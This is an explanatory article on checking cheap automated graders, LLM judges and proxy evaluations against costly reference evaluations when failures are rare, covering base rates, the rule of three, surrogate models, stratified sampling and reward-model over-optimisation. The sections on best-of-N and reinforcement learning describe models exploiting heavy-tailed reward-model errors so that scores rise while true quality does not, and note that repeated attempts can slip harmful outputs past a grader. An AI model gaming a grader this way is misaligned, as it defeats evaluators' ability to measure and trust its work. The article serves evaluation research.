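# Checking cheap automated graders and proxy evaluations against costly reference evaluations when failures are rare

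## What is being checked, and why rare failures make it hard

People test an AI system, or a machine such as a self-driving car, by running it on a set of cases and scoring what it does. The most trusted scoring is usually slow and expensive. For example, doctors read a chatbot's replies to distressed users; a maintainer, who helps decide which changes go into a software project, reads a proposed patch line by line; or a fleet of cars drives for years while someone counts the crashes. A reference evaluation is a measurement of this kind, which people treat as the standard even if it contains errors. Hardly anyone can afford it for every output of every version of a system, so developers use something cheaper instead.

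A cheap grader is an automatic procedure that scores an output in place of the reference. In coding it is typically a set of unit tests, small programs that run the new code and compare its results with the expected ones. In AI safety testing it is often an LLM judge, a large language model that reads another model's answer and decides whether the answer is harmful. A proxy evaluation is a bigger thing, a whole test (cases and scoring together) that stands in for a costlier or more realistic one. Driving has the clearest examples. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reconstructed fatal crashes that human drivers had had in Chandler, Arizona, and put its own software into the simulated scenes. The software avoided every crash when it took the role of the driver who had started it, and 82% when it took the role of the one who had to respond. The reference here is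 the road itself, meaning crashes per mile of real driverless driving. (Engineers sometimes replace the simulator too, with a surrogate model, a fast approximation of an expensive simulation.)

Developers usually check an automated grader or proxy evaluation by measuring how often it agrees with the reference evaluation. This rate can be misleading when failures are rare. If one output in a thousand is harmful, a grader can agree with the reference almost all the time and still miss most of the harmful outputs.

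### The scorer and the cases

Replacing a costly scorer with a cheap one is different from replacing real cases with easily obtained ones, but people often confuse the two.

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects. An agent writes a patch for each issue, and unit tests decide whether the patch passes. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, compared those tests with human review of the same patches. Four active maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a person or a machine had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for noise in their decisions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer ones have since surpassed them. Because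 only the scorer changed, the comparison shows how the tests differ from maintainers' judgment, but not whether the issues resemble the work that programmers actually need done. METR also points out that its agents had one attempt each, whereas a human developer would revise after comments.

For sensitive conversations, OpenAI did the opposite and changed the cases. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes new tests on mental health and emotional reliance, built from cases that its existing models were handling badly. It warns that "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic." This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but even if a perfect psychiatrist scored every test conversation, the result would not be the rate at which ChatGPT fails its users, because ordinary traffic contains very few such conversations. Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on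 users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* (2025) reports OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show signs of a possible mental health emergency, which is about 560,000 people out of 800 million users. Failures are rarer still, since the model answers some of those people well.

A benchmark can have faults in both its scorer and its cases. OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, and estimates in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some faults are in the scorer, where overly strict tests reject correct patches over details the instructions never mentioned, and low-coverage tests accept incomplete patches. Others are in the cases, where the instructions leave out a requirement or point the model towards the wrong behaviour, and better tests would not fix misleading instructions.

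Waymo's Chandler study falls between the two. Its cases are real fatal crashes, but all of them happened to human drivers, so they cannot include a crash that only a computer would cause, however accurate the simulator is.

### The two-by-two table

Suppose a grader meant to flag harmful outputs has scored 100,000 outputs, of which 100 are harmful. It passes 40 of the harmful outputs and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones.

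| | Harmful (reference) | Fine (reference) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader flags it | 60 | about 500 | about 560 |
| Grader passes it | 40 | about 99,400 | about 99,440 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all cases that are true failures, here 100 in 100,000, or 0.1%. The miss rate is the share of true failures that the grader passes, here 40 in 100, and sensitivity is one minus the miss rate. The false alarm rate is the share of fine cases that the grader flags, here 0.5%, and specificity is one minus the false alarm rate. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true failures, here 60 in about 560, or roughly 11%. Accuracy is the share of all cases on which the grader and the reference agree. Here they agree on 60 failures and 99,400 fine cases, so accuracy is 99.46%.

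A grader that never flags anything scores 99.9%.

That comparison is the clearest reason to distrust accuracy as a summary. The useless grader scores higher because accuracy counts a missed harmful output and a false alarm as one error each, and a grader that never flags anything avoids all false alarms, which are the more common error.

Precision suffers most when failures are rare, and doctors have known this for a long time. Smith, Winkler and Fryback (2000), in *The First Positive*, wrote out the arithmetic for medical screening:

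precision = (prevalence × sensitivity) / (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false alarm rate)

One of the three had a newborn daughter, Casey, who had tested positive for a genetic disorder that affects perhaps one baby in 250,000. The test was new and had previously screened 13,000 newborns without a positive. If its false alarm rate was zero, as that record might suggest, Casey certainly had the disorder. If the rate was one in 13,000, her chance of having it was 4.9%. Lowering the assumed sensitivity from 100% to 90% only reduced that chance to 4.5%. Smith and colleagues estimated 5.3% by combining the screening record with a prior guess at how often such tests err. Casey turned out not to have the disorder.

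The grader in the table behaves the same way. Halving its miss rate raises precision only from 11% to 14%, while halving its false alarm rate raises it to 19%. If the original grader is tested on a set in which half the outputs are harmful, its precision rises to 99% and its accuracy falls to about 80%, although the grader hasn't changed. Precision and accuracy therefore don't carry over from one mix of cases to another. The miss rate and the false alarm rate may carry over if the harmful and fine outputs in the test set resemble those in use.

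When failures are rare, the number of flags is also a poor estimate of the number of failures. At a true prevalence of 0.1%, or 100 failures per 100,000 outputs, the grader flags 560 outputs, so a developer who reports that count overstates harm more than fivefold. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) multiplies such counts by the judge's precision, which removes the false alarms and leaves 60, but does not add back the 40 failures the grader missed.

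A fuller correction uses both error rates. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, write the share of flagged outputs as

flagged share = false alarm rate + (sensitivity − false alarm rate) × prevalence

and anyone who knows the two error rates can solve this for prevalence. With the right values the answer is 100 harmful outputs, as it should be. But suppose the developer believes the false alarm rate to be 0.55% when it is really 0.5%. The answer drops to 16. At 0.56% it falls just below zero. To know the false alarm rate to within 0.05 of a percentage point, with the usual 95% confidence, the developer would need reference labels for about 76,000 fine outputs, which is most of the pool and defeats the purpose of having a cheap grader.

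### What a clean sample is worth

A natural way to check the grader is to have experts label a random sample of outputs and compare their labels with the grader's. Suppose they label 500 outputs. Each has a 99.9% chance of being harmless, so there is about a 61% chance (0.999^500) that the sample contains no harmful outputs. Such a sample gives a decent first estimate of the false alarm rate but no information about the miss rate.

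A standard way to interpret a clean sample is the rule of three, which says that after n independent cases with no failures, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3/n. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately that bound. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) presented the rule, for n above 30, to fellow surgeons who were claiming operations with no complications. For 500 clean outputs the bound is 0.6%, which allows for 600 harmful outputs in a pool of 100,000, six times the real number.

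Checking for rare, grave events requires a very large n. Kalra and Paddock's RAND Corporation report, *Driving to Safety*, starts from the American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that they were no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. This is the lenient case because it assumes no deaths. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require data on about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles.

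The relative precision of an estimated failure rate depends on the number of failures observed, so the required 96 failures stays the same however rare they are. Rarity only changes how many outputs experts must label to find each failure. If one output in a thousand is harmful, finding 96 failures takes about 96,000 expert labels.

Waymo's crash record is an example of how much data it takes to measure rare failures. Waymo (2026) reported no crashes with serious or fatal injuries in more than 5.4 million driverless miles in Atlanta, where typical human drivers would have had about 1.2. This is weak evidence of safety, because drivers of average safety would also have none over that distance about 30% of the time. Across all its cities, Waymo had covered 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, with 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than its human benchmark. That is 55 fewer crashes,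 too large a difference to be luck. Waymo still does not publish a comparison for deaths alone, because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant one.

The same logic applies to the grader's miss rate, except that the relevant n is the number of harmful outputs in the sample, and the sample's total size hardly matters. Finding ten harmful outputs takes about 10,000 random labels. If the grader catches all ten, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%. If it misses four, the 95% interval runs from 12% to 74%, so even after paying for 10,000 expert labels, a developer can't tell whether the grader is quite good or quite bad. This is why there is interest in allocating labels less evenly than a random draw does.

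The bound from a zero count also depends on how thorough the detection was. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper for people who compile medical evidence, advises them to check this before applying the rule of three to any "zero events" result. The bound has to be wider when a cheap grader did the detecting, because the grader may miss failures. Suppose it misses 40% of them, and none of the outputs it flags out of n is a true failure. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about 5/n. No bound can be calculated if the miss rate is unknown.

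### Errors in the reference

Reference labels can also be wrong. METR mixed into its review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted years before, and the maintainers accepted only about 68% of them. METR therefore divides every score by 0.68, so an agent whose patches the maintainers merge 34% of the time gets a score of 50%. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, OpenAI had the same suspicious tasks examined by software agents, with a researcher making the final call, and by teams of five engineers. The agent route found 200 broken tasks and the engineers found 249. The gap was proportionally wider for low-coverage tests, the fault that lets bad patches through. Engineers named it as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agent route in 4.1%. When clinicians rated ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations, they agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time, according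 to The Star's *How OpenAI is making ChatGPT safer space for mental health conversations* (2025).

Raw agreement percentages like these have the same weakness as accuracy, because two raters who both call nearly everything fine will almost always agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label, from the observed agreement. It then divides the result by one minus the chance agreement. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

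Researchers also use kappa to compare graders with people. The grader in the table agrees with the reference on 99.46% of outputs, but chance alone would give 99.34%, so its kappa is only 0.18. An average kappa can hide large differences between the qualities being rated. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, cites a study of empathic communication in which the weighted kappa (a version that gives partial credit for near misses) between expert and LLM ratings ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 dimensions. Kim objects to the common practice of computing agreement on a convenience sample and then using the model for all further scoring. Kim argues that high agreement does not establish that the model and the experts are rating the same thing.

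When failures are rare, even small errors in the reference labels can badly distort the grader's measured miss rate. Suppose 100 of 100,000 outputs are harmful, and the experts wrongly label only 0.1% of the fine ones as harmful. That adds about 100 false "harmful" labels, as many as there are real ones. The grader will correctly pass nearly all of these outputs, but each pass will count as a miss, so a true miss rate of 40% will measure as about 70%. The measured rate can also be too low, because it leaves out harmful outputs that both the experts and the grader overlook.

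### Severity

Rare failures are often serious, but rarity and seriousness are different properties. Kalra and Paddock give 190 reported crashes, 77 reported injuries and 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles that Americans drive, so a crash rate mostly counts minor crashes. Of the collisions that Waymo has to report, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41% changed the speed of the vehicles involved by less than one mile an hour.

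The table does not show how severe each failure is. Suppose that five of the 100 harmful outputs could get somebody killed and the other 95 are merely rude. A grader with a 40% miss rate could catch all five or miss all five. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) lists confusing minor errors with life-threatening ones as a danger that is both harmful and hard to detect, and recommends testing LLM judges on known errors across the range of severity.

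Splitting the counts by severity helps, but it can make a more dangerous system look safer. Waymo counts serious injuries and deaths together, as "serious injury or worse", because a vehicle that turned serious injuries into deaths would otherwise appear to improve on serious injuries.

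## What mathematics shows about average accuracy and rare failures

Many graders produce a number first. An LLM judge scores a reply from 1 to 10, or a simulator calculates how many metres separated two cars, and someone then picks a threshold and counts everything below it as a failure. A cheap grader whose numbers are close to the reference on average can still give a failure count that is far from the reference's. Engineers also rely on average closeness when they estimate how often a structure will break, and mathematicians have worked out fairly exactly when this gives the wrong failure rate.

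In that field a limit state function, g, gives the safety margin in a single case. Its input, Z, collects everything uncertain about the case, such as the load on a beam and the stiffness of its steel. The system fails when g(Z) is below zero, and the failure probability is the chance that a randomly drawn Z makes g negative. Computing g once can take a long simulation, so engineers fit a surrogate model, g_N, to a modest number of true runs and count how often g_N is negative instead. (N indexes how elaborate the surrogate is, and a larger N normally means a closer fit.)

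### Two counterexamples

Li and Xiu (2010), in *Evaluation of failure probability via surrogate models*, showed that this count can be badly wrong however close g_N is to g. In their simplest example, g = 0 in every case. A case fails only when g is below zero, so the true failure probability is 0. Let the surrogate be g_N = −1/N. Its error is 1/N, which shrinks towards zero as N grows. But g_N is negative in every case, for every N, so the estimated failure probability is always 1.

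Their other example seems closer to a problem an engineer might meet. Z is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and g is −1 when Z is negative and 0 when Z is positive. Failure means g is below zero, so the true failure probability is 1/2. The surrogate is a standard polynomial approximation whose mean squared error goes to zero as its degree rises. A polynomial can't jump from −1 to 0, so it oscillates around both values. The oscillation around −1 doesn't affect the estimate, since −0.98 and −1.02 are both failures, but around 0 the polynomial is below zero about half the time. The surrogate therefore correctly counts all negative values of Z as failures but also wrongly counts about half of the positive ones. This gives an estimated failure probability of about 3/4, which doesn't improve with a higher degree.

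A failure count depends only on which side of the threshold each case falls, whereas average error measures how far the proxy's scores are from the reference scores. A tiny error near the threshold can therefore change the count more than a large error far from it.

In both examples, at least half of all cases fall exactly on the threshold, which hardly ever happens with a physical quantity like the bending of a beam. Without such a concentration, the surrogate's failure count approaches the true count as the fit improves. Graders of text are more prone to this problem because people score text in whole numbers. Experts who rate replies from 1 to 5 and fail everything below 3 will give many replies exactly 3, and a judge trained to predict their ratings may well give those replies 2.98, wrongly failing them.

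Even without a pile-up, a surrogate's estimates can converge on the truth too late to be useful. Suppose 0.1% of cases fail, each with g = −1, and the surrogate gives +1 for those cases and the exact value for all others. Its average error is only 0.002, but it misses every failure, so it is as useless as the grader that never flags anything.

### Running the true model near the threshold

Li and Xiu's remedy is to pay for the true model only where the surrogate's sign is in doubt:

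1. Fit a surrogate g_N and choose a positive number γ (gamma).
2. Draw a large number of random cases and compute g_N for all of them, which costs almost nothing.
3. Where g_N is below −γ, count a failure. Where it is above γ, count a pass.
4. Where g_N lies between −γ and γ, run the true model and go by the sign of g.
5. Divide the number of failures by the number of cases.

When γ = 0, this is the plain surrogate count, and when γ is very large, it is the same as running the true model on everything.

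Their theorem gives a safe width for the band. It uses the Lᵖ error of the surrogate, which is the average of |g − g_N|ᵖ over all cases, raised to the power 1/p. For p = 1 this is the ordinary average error and for p = 2 the root-mean-square error. The hybrid estimate lies within ε of the true failure probability whenever γ is larger than

ε^(−1/p) × (Lᵖ error of g_N)

The method can misjudge a case only outside the band, where g_N is more than γ from zero, and only if g lies on the other side of zero. Then g and g_N differ by more than γ, so the share of misjudged cases is at most q, the share of cases where the surrogate is off by more than γ. Those cases contribute at least q × γᵖ to the average of |g − g_N|ᵖ, so q is at most (Lᵖ error / γ)ᵖ. Setting this bound equal to ε and solving for γ gives the formula.

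If a surrogate has a root-mean-square error of 0.01, getting the failure probability right to within ε = 10⁻⁴ requires γ = 0.01 / √(10⁻⁴) = 1. For ε = 10⁻⁶, γ must be 10, a thousand times the typical error. An estimate that may be off by 10⁻⁴ is useless when the true probability is 10⁻⁵, so rare failures require a small ε. The band therefore widens as failures get rarer. If the margin g only ranges from −5 to 5, a band of 10 includes every case, so it saves nothing.

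Some surrogates require this bound, even though it looks too conservative. For example, a surrogate that is off by 10 in one case per million and exact in all others has a root-mean-square error of 0.01. Comparing it with the true model on 10,000 random cases would reveal no error about 99% of the time.

A uniform error bound, such as a guarantee that the surrogate is never off by more than 0.01, gives a much better result. Then γ = 0.01 is enough for every ε, because no case outside the band can have the wrong sign. This corresponds to letting p grow without limit in the formula, so that ε^(−1/p) tends to 1. Gaymann, Cardenas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Integration of Local and Global Surrogates for Failure Probability Estimation* that the hybrid method needs a surrogate with a good fit in this strong sense, or too many cases fall in the band and need the reference evaluation. I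 know of no one who has such a guarantee for an LLM judge.

Engineers seldom know the surrogate's error either, so Li and Xiu also offer a version without γ. It starts from the surrogate's failure count, then reruns cases through the true model in batches, beginning with those whose g_N is nearest zero. It stops when a batch no longer changes the estimate. Li and Xiu tested it on a simple decay equation with a failure probability of 0.0036, using a million random cases and batches of 100. With a polynomial of degree 11 as the surrogate, 300 runs of the true model gave the same estimate as a million would have. With degree 5, the procedure stopped after 1,000 runs and was off by 0.0025, about 70% of the true value. A batch without corrections is only weak evidence that cases with g_N further from zero need none.

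### How small errors grow

Ramu, Kim and Haftka (2006), in *Error Amplification in Failure Probability Estimates of Small Errors*, found the same trouble in two less contrived problems. The first was a beam, fixed at one end, that fails if its loaded tip bends more than 2.5 inches. The second was Branin-Hoo, a standard test function whose failures lie in small regions surrounded by safe cases. For each, they fitted a polynomial to 25 true runs and compared failure counts on 100,000 random cases. They judged the fit by R², the share of the output's variation that the polynomial reproduces, where 1 is perfect.

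| Problem and where the 25 runs lay | R² | True failure probability | Surrogate's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam, near the average case | 0.9998 | 0.00174 | 0.00081 |
| Beam, spread widely | 0.980 | 0.00174 | 0.00529 |
| Branin-Hoo, near the average case | 0.9999 | 0.0014 | 0.0072 |
| Branin-Hoo, spread widely | 0.9989 | 0.0014 | 0.0013 |
| Branin-Hoo with other inputs, near the average case | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0 |
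| Branin-Hoo with other inputs, spread widely | 0.994 | 0.002 | 0 |

In the first row, the surrogate missed more than half of the failures. Its 25 runs lay around typical loads, but the failures lie far out in the tail, so the polynomial had to extrapolate. Spreading the runs more widely made the overall fit worse and gave an estimate three times too high. The best fit in the table gave an estimate five times too high. In the last two rows, the polynomial smoothed the islands away. The one good estimate was partly luck, since with a threshold of 11 instead of 4 the same surrogate would have found only about half of the failures.

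R² somewhat overstates these surrogates' accuracy, because Ramu and colleagues computed it at the same 25 points they had fitted. On the fresh cases, the first beam surrogate gave an average margin of 0.65 when the true average was 0.58 (on a scale that runs to about 1), so it was slightly inaccurate even on ordinary cases. These are also small problems with simple polynomials, but the mistake of treating a good overall fit as evidence about the tail doesn't depend on the type of surrogate.

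### Spending true runs where they matter

Recent methods concentrate the true runs near the failure boundary. *Two-stage Design for Failure Probability Estimation with Gaussian Process Surrogates* (Booth and Renganathan, 2025) uses a surrogate that estimates its own uncertainty, which gives every case an estimated probability of failing. The method first uses true runs to locate the boundary. Booth and Renganathan find that this learning soon levels off, and they then run the true model on the random cases whose pass-or-fail call is most uncertain. A few hundred true runs were enough in their tests, which included a simulation of air flowing round a wing section. Gaymann and colleagues instead fit extra surrogates inside the band, so that fewer of the cases there need the true model.

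Concentrating effort on known failure boundaries can miss a separate region of failures elsewhere. Gao and Karniadakis (2026), in *Proposal-Guided Greedy Surrogate Refinement for PDE-Driven High-Dimensional Rare-Event Estimation*, pick points that are near the estimated boundary and unlike the points they have already run. Renganathan and Booth (2026), in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, warn that an earlier method can miss isolated failure regions if its starting points are too similar. Their own method keeps drawing some cases from the original distribution, then reweights the results to correct for the uneven sampling, as stratified sampling does. They prove that it covers the whole space as the number of true runs grows without limit, but this doesn't guarantee coverage with a finite number of runs.

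Bousquet (2024), in *Computing conservative probabilities of rare events with surrogates*, objects to this kind of guarantee. Bousquet works at EDF, the French electricity company, where a failure can mean a nuclear accident. Regulators in that field want an upper bound on the failure probability that holds for the runs actually made and is not too loose, ideally within a factor of ten of the true value. Bousquet concludes that most surrogate methods still can't supply such a bound. The strongest bounds depend on geometric properties of g, which are hard to check when g is a black box.

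These methods all need a score that shows how close a case is to the threshold, and an AI grader's score may not show this. If a grader gives a dangerous reply 9 out of 10, the reply falls far outside any band around the threshold, so even careful checking of the borderline replies will never find it.

### Searching until the grader flags something

So far the cases have come from a fixed distribution. Testers often search instead. They make thousands of attempts to get a harmful reply out of a model and report success as soon as the grader flags one. If the grader's false alarm rate is f and its mistakes are independent of one another, then N harmless replies produce at least one false flag with probability

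1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

With f = 0.1%, the chance of at least one false flag is 9.5% after 100 tries, 50% after 693 and 99.995% after 10,000. At 10,000 tries per prompt, a perfectly safe model would get about ten false flags on each prompt and look unsafe on almost all of them. To keep the chance of a false flag below 5% over 10,000 tries, f must be about 5 in a million or less. By the rule of three, demonstrating that takes about 585,000 harmless replies with no false flags.

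Independence is a strong assumption, though. Suppose all the false alarms come from 1% of prompts, on which the grader wrongly flags one reply in ten. The average false alarm rate is still 0.1%, but 10,000 tries per prompt would produce false "breaks" on only that 1% of prompts. The average rate doesn't determine how a grader behaves under search, so people have to measure that behavior with repeated sampling.

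The same formula gives the chance that someone trying repeatedly to get a harmful output past a grader will succeed, with the miss rate in place of f. If the grader misses 1% of harmful outputs, someone who makes a hundred independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

### Selecting the highest score

Developers also use graders to get better answers. A reward model is an automated grader that returns a number, and it is usually trained on people's preferences. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers and the developer keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Reinforcement learning trains the model itself to write high-scoring answers.

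Low average error gives little protection here. Suppose a reward model scores every answer exactly right on a scale from 0 to 1, except that it gives a perfect 1 to one kind of worthless answer, which makes up 0.1% of the total. Its average error is 0.001. By the formula above, it picks a worthless answer about 1% of the time with N = 10 and 99.995% of the time with N = 10,000. At N = 10,000, the regret, meaning the quality lost compared with the best available choice, is almost total.

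Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove a general version in *Whether or Where?*. If the average true quality of answers at each score rank is the same for two reward models, except in the top fraction δ of scores, their best-of-N results differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ᴺ times the full range of quality. A defect confined to the top 0.1% of scores can therefore change the result by at most about 1% of that range at N = 10, but by nearly all of it at N = 10,000. A test with 32 candidates per prompt can't rule out such a defect.

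If a grader is never off by more than 0.01, the answer it scores highest is at most 0.02 worse than the best candidate, however many candidates there are. Without a limit on the grader's error, the outcome depends on how common extreme errors are.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) analysed this for reinforcement learning in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They write the score as U = V + X, where V is the true quality and X is the reward model's error. Developers usually penalise the trained model for drifting from the original, and measure the drift by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Developers hope that a model that stays close to the original can't exploit the reward model much.

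Limiting a model's KL divergence from its original version may not stop it from exploiting a grader's errors if those errors have a heavy tail. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−ax), so extreme values are not very rare. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the scores U have a heavy tail, some trained model has an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original. To construct one, take all outputs that score above some large t and raise their combined probability to c/t. Each scores at least t, so the average score rises by at least about c. The divergence is roughly (c/t) × log(1/P(U > t)). With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as t increases. If the heavy tail comes from the errors, the average score can rise by any amount while hardly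 any outputs change and true quality does not improve.

By contrast, when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, true quality rises without limit as developers relax the penalty, provided that quality has no upper limit. Intuitively, a very high score most likely comes partly from high quality when errors are light-tailed, but is better explained by a single extreme error when they are heavy-tailed.

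The optimistic theorem requires independence, which Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate. The pessimistic theorem doesn't require it, but it shows only that bad solutions exist. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training would more likely increase both the score and the divergence, in which case quality might still improve.

They also measured two reward models of the time, running a small OpenAssistant model on 30,000 sequences of random tokens and Starling 7B-alpha on 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. Both sets of scores looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed. Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to interpret. A direct search for sequences with unusually high scores found a best of 2.24 against an average of 0.33, and that sequence was so improbable that a model could gain almost nothing by producing it. These results are decent evidence about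 typical scores but much weaker evidence about the extreme tail, since the search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences. A light-tailed score also doesn't strictly imply a light-tailed error. Two years later, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) similarly described widely used open reward models as approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts, and heavy tails had to be added artificially to test its methods.

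### When errors depend on quality

Later theory has mostly dropped the assumption that the error is independent of the goal, and without it light tails offer much less protection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, had also traced the damage to the tail of the gap between goal and measure, and distinguished over-optimisation that is merely useless from over-optimisation that does harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds that the relationship between the error and the goal matters too, and gives an example in which a lighter tail makes true quality collapse faster. Gui and colleagues show that even with Gaussian errors, best-of-N can do worse than picking an answer at random if the errors are larger for bad answers than for good ones.

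Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat the case where answers are simply right or wrong. Suppose the scores of right answers follow a normal distribution with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers one with μ_w and σ_w. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, best-of-N improves at first and then gets worse, and in the limit it always picks a wrong answer. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at around

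N* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

Let the means differ by 1 and σ_c be 1. If σ_w is 1.25, the reward model prefers the right answer in 73% of right-wrong pairs, and N* is about 3,000. If σ_w is 1.5, it prefers the right answer in 71% of pairs, and N* is about 7. Hardly anyone would choose between two graders over a difference of two points in accuracy, yet one of them goes bad hundreds of times sooner. (The formula is a large-N approximation, so the 7 is only a rough guide.)

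Gui and colleagues tested 13 real reward models for this problem on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 candidate answers per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, the answers in the top eighth of scores were worse than average, and all six were in code generation. Three of those reward models did harm as soon as there was any choice between candidates, lowering the share of correct programs by 8 to 17 percentage points. One of the three was a Starling model, from the family whose scores had looked reassuringly light-tailed.

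The same experiment also provides the best evidence in favour of average accuracy. Gui and colleagues asked which statistic best predicted where a cap on N would help. Their measure of the top scores reached an AUC of 0.983, where AUC is the chance that the statistic ranks a random affected case above a random unaffected one. Ordinary ranking accuracy, which averages over all pairs of answers, reached 0.972, a difference within the noise. So average accuracy is a useful warning sign for faults large enough to show among 32 candidates, but the experiment provides no evidence about faults in the top thousandth.

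Average accuracy is a less reliable guide when a reward model is used for reinforcement learning. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still make training arbitrarily slow if its scores are too close together. A perfect ranking is always optimal in best-of-N, which keeps the highest-scoring of N answers. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) cites findings that ranking accuracy often correlates poorly with the quality of the trained model. It proposes weighting each ranking mistake by the harm it does in training. The weighted measure usually correlated better, but the correlation could still be weak.

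If some mistakes matter so much more than others, it makes sense to choose which outputs get true labels accordingly. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) studies how to use a limited number of true labels to repair a reward model before training against it, and finds that the choice of outputs to label governs the eventual regret. The harmful errors tend to be among very high-scoring outputs, which the original model seldom produces, so a random sample of its outputs will contain few of these errors.

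## Choosing which cases get a costly label

A developer who can afford only 500 expert labels can choose which outputs get them rather than picking at random. In the example pool of 100,000 outputs, the grader flagged 560, of which 60 are harmful, and passed 99,440, of which 40 are harmful. A flagged output is more than 250 times as likely to be harmful as a passed one, so it seems natural to label a much larger share of the flagged outputs than of the passed ones.

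Suppose the experts label 250 outputs from each group, picked at random. Among the flagged ones they will find about 27 harmful outputs. Scaled up to all 560 flagged outputs, that gives an estimate of about 60, with a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of about 8, which is good enough for most purposes. The estimate for the passed outputs is much less reliable. About 90% of the time, the 250 labels there turn up nothing harmful, and by the rule of three that result is consistent with as many as roughly 1,200 missed failures, thirty times the true number. The rest of the time the experts find one, or very occasionally two. Each label in this group represents 398 outputs, so finding one harmful output raises the estimate of missed failures from 0 to 398. The developer's estimated total is therefore almost always about 60 or about 460, and practically never close to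 the true total of 100.

This is stratified sampling, and the developer's estimate is the stratified mean:

θ̂ = Σ a_h × ȳ_h

Here θ̂ is the estimated prevalence, Σ sums over the strata, a_h is stratum h's share of the pool, and ȳ_h is the share of labelled outputs in stratum h that the experts call harmful. If the experts pick at random within each stratum, the estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over all the samples they might have drawn equals the true value. Any one sample can still give an estimate far from the true value. For example, an estimate that is 60 nine times out of ten and 460 the tenth time averages 100.

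The expected squared error of the estimate is

Σ a_h² × S_h² × (1/n_h − 1/N_h)

where S_h is the standard deviation of the true labels in stratum h, n_h is the number of outputs the experts label there, and N_h is the number it contains. For the 250–250 split, this gives a standard error of 126 harmful outputs. A plain random sample of 500 would have had one of 141. The extra labels on flagged outputs bought very little, because nearly all of the error comes from the passed ones.

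Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, is the split that makes this error as small as possible:

n_h = L × a_h S_h / Σ_j a_j S_j

L is the total number of labels, and the sum in the denominator runs over all strata. The formula gives more labels to strata that are large or whose true labels vary a lot. In the example, it gives only 40 labels to the flagged outputs and 460 to the passed ones, roughly the reverse of the split that seemed natural. The standard error falls to 97, still about as large as the number of harmful outputs. The developer couldn't have worked out this split in advance, because S_h for the passed outputs depends on how many failures the grader missed. If a pilot round of labelling finds no misses, the estimated S_h is zero, and the formula allocates no more labels to the passed outputs.

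### Splitting the passed outputs by score

Many graders give a score as well as a verdict, so the developer can separate outputs that barely passed from those that passed by a wide margin. Suppose 1,440 of the passed outputs scored close to the threshold, and 30 of the 40 missed failures are among them. The developer could then divide the experts' 500 labels as follows.

| Stratum | Outputs | Truly harmful | Labels | Typical result |
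|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 560 | 60 | 150 | about 60, standard error 12 |
| Passed, near the threshold | 1,440 | 30 | 150 | about 30, standard error 16 |
| Passed, far from the threshold | 98,000 | 10 | 200 | none found, 98% of the time |

The developer now typically finds evidence of about 90 of the 100 harmful outputs, where the two-way split usually found evidence of 60. This gain comes entirely from the middle row. The sample from the bottom row contained no failures, but that row could still hold almost 1,500. The upper bound on the total has risen slightly because fewer labels went to the bulk of the pool. To rule out ten or more failures among the bottom row's 98,000 outputs with 95% confidence, the experts would have to label about 25,000 of them and find no failures.

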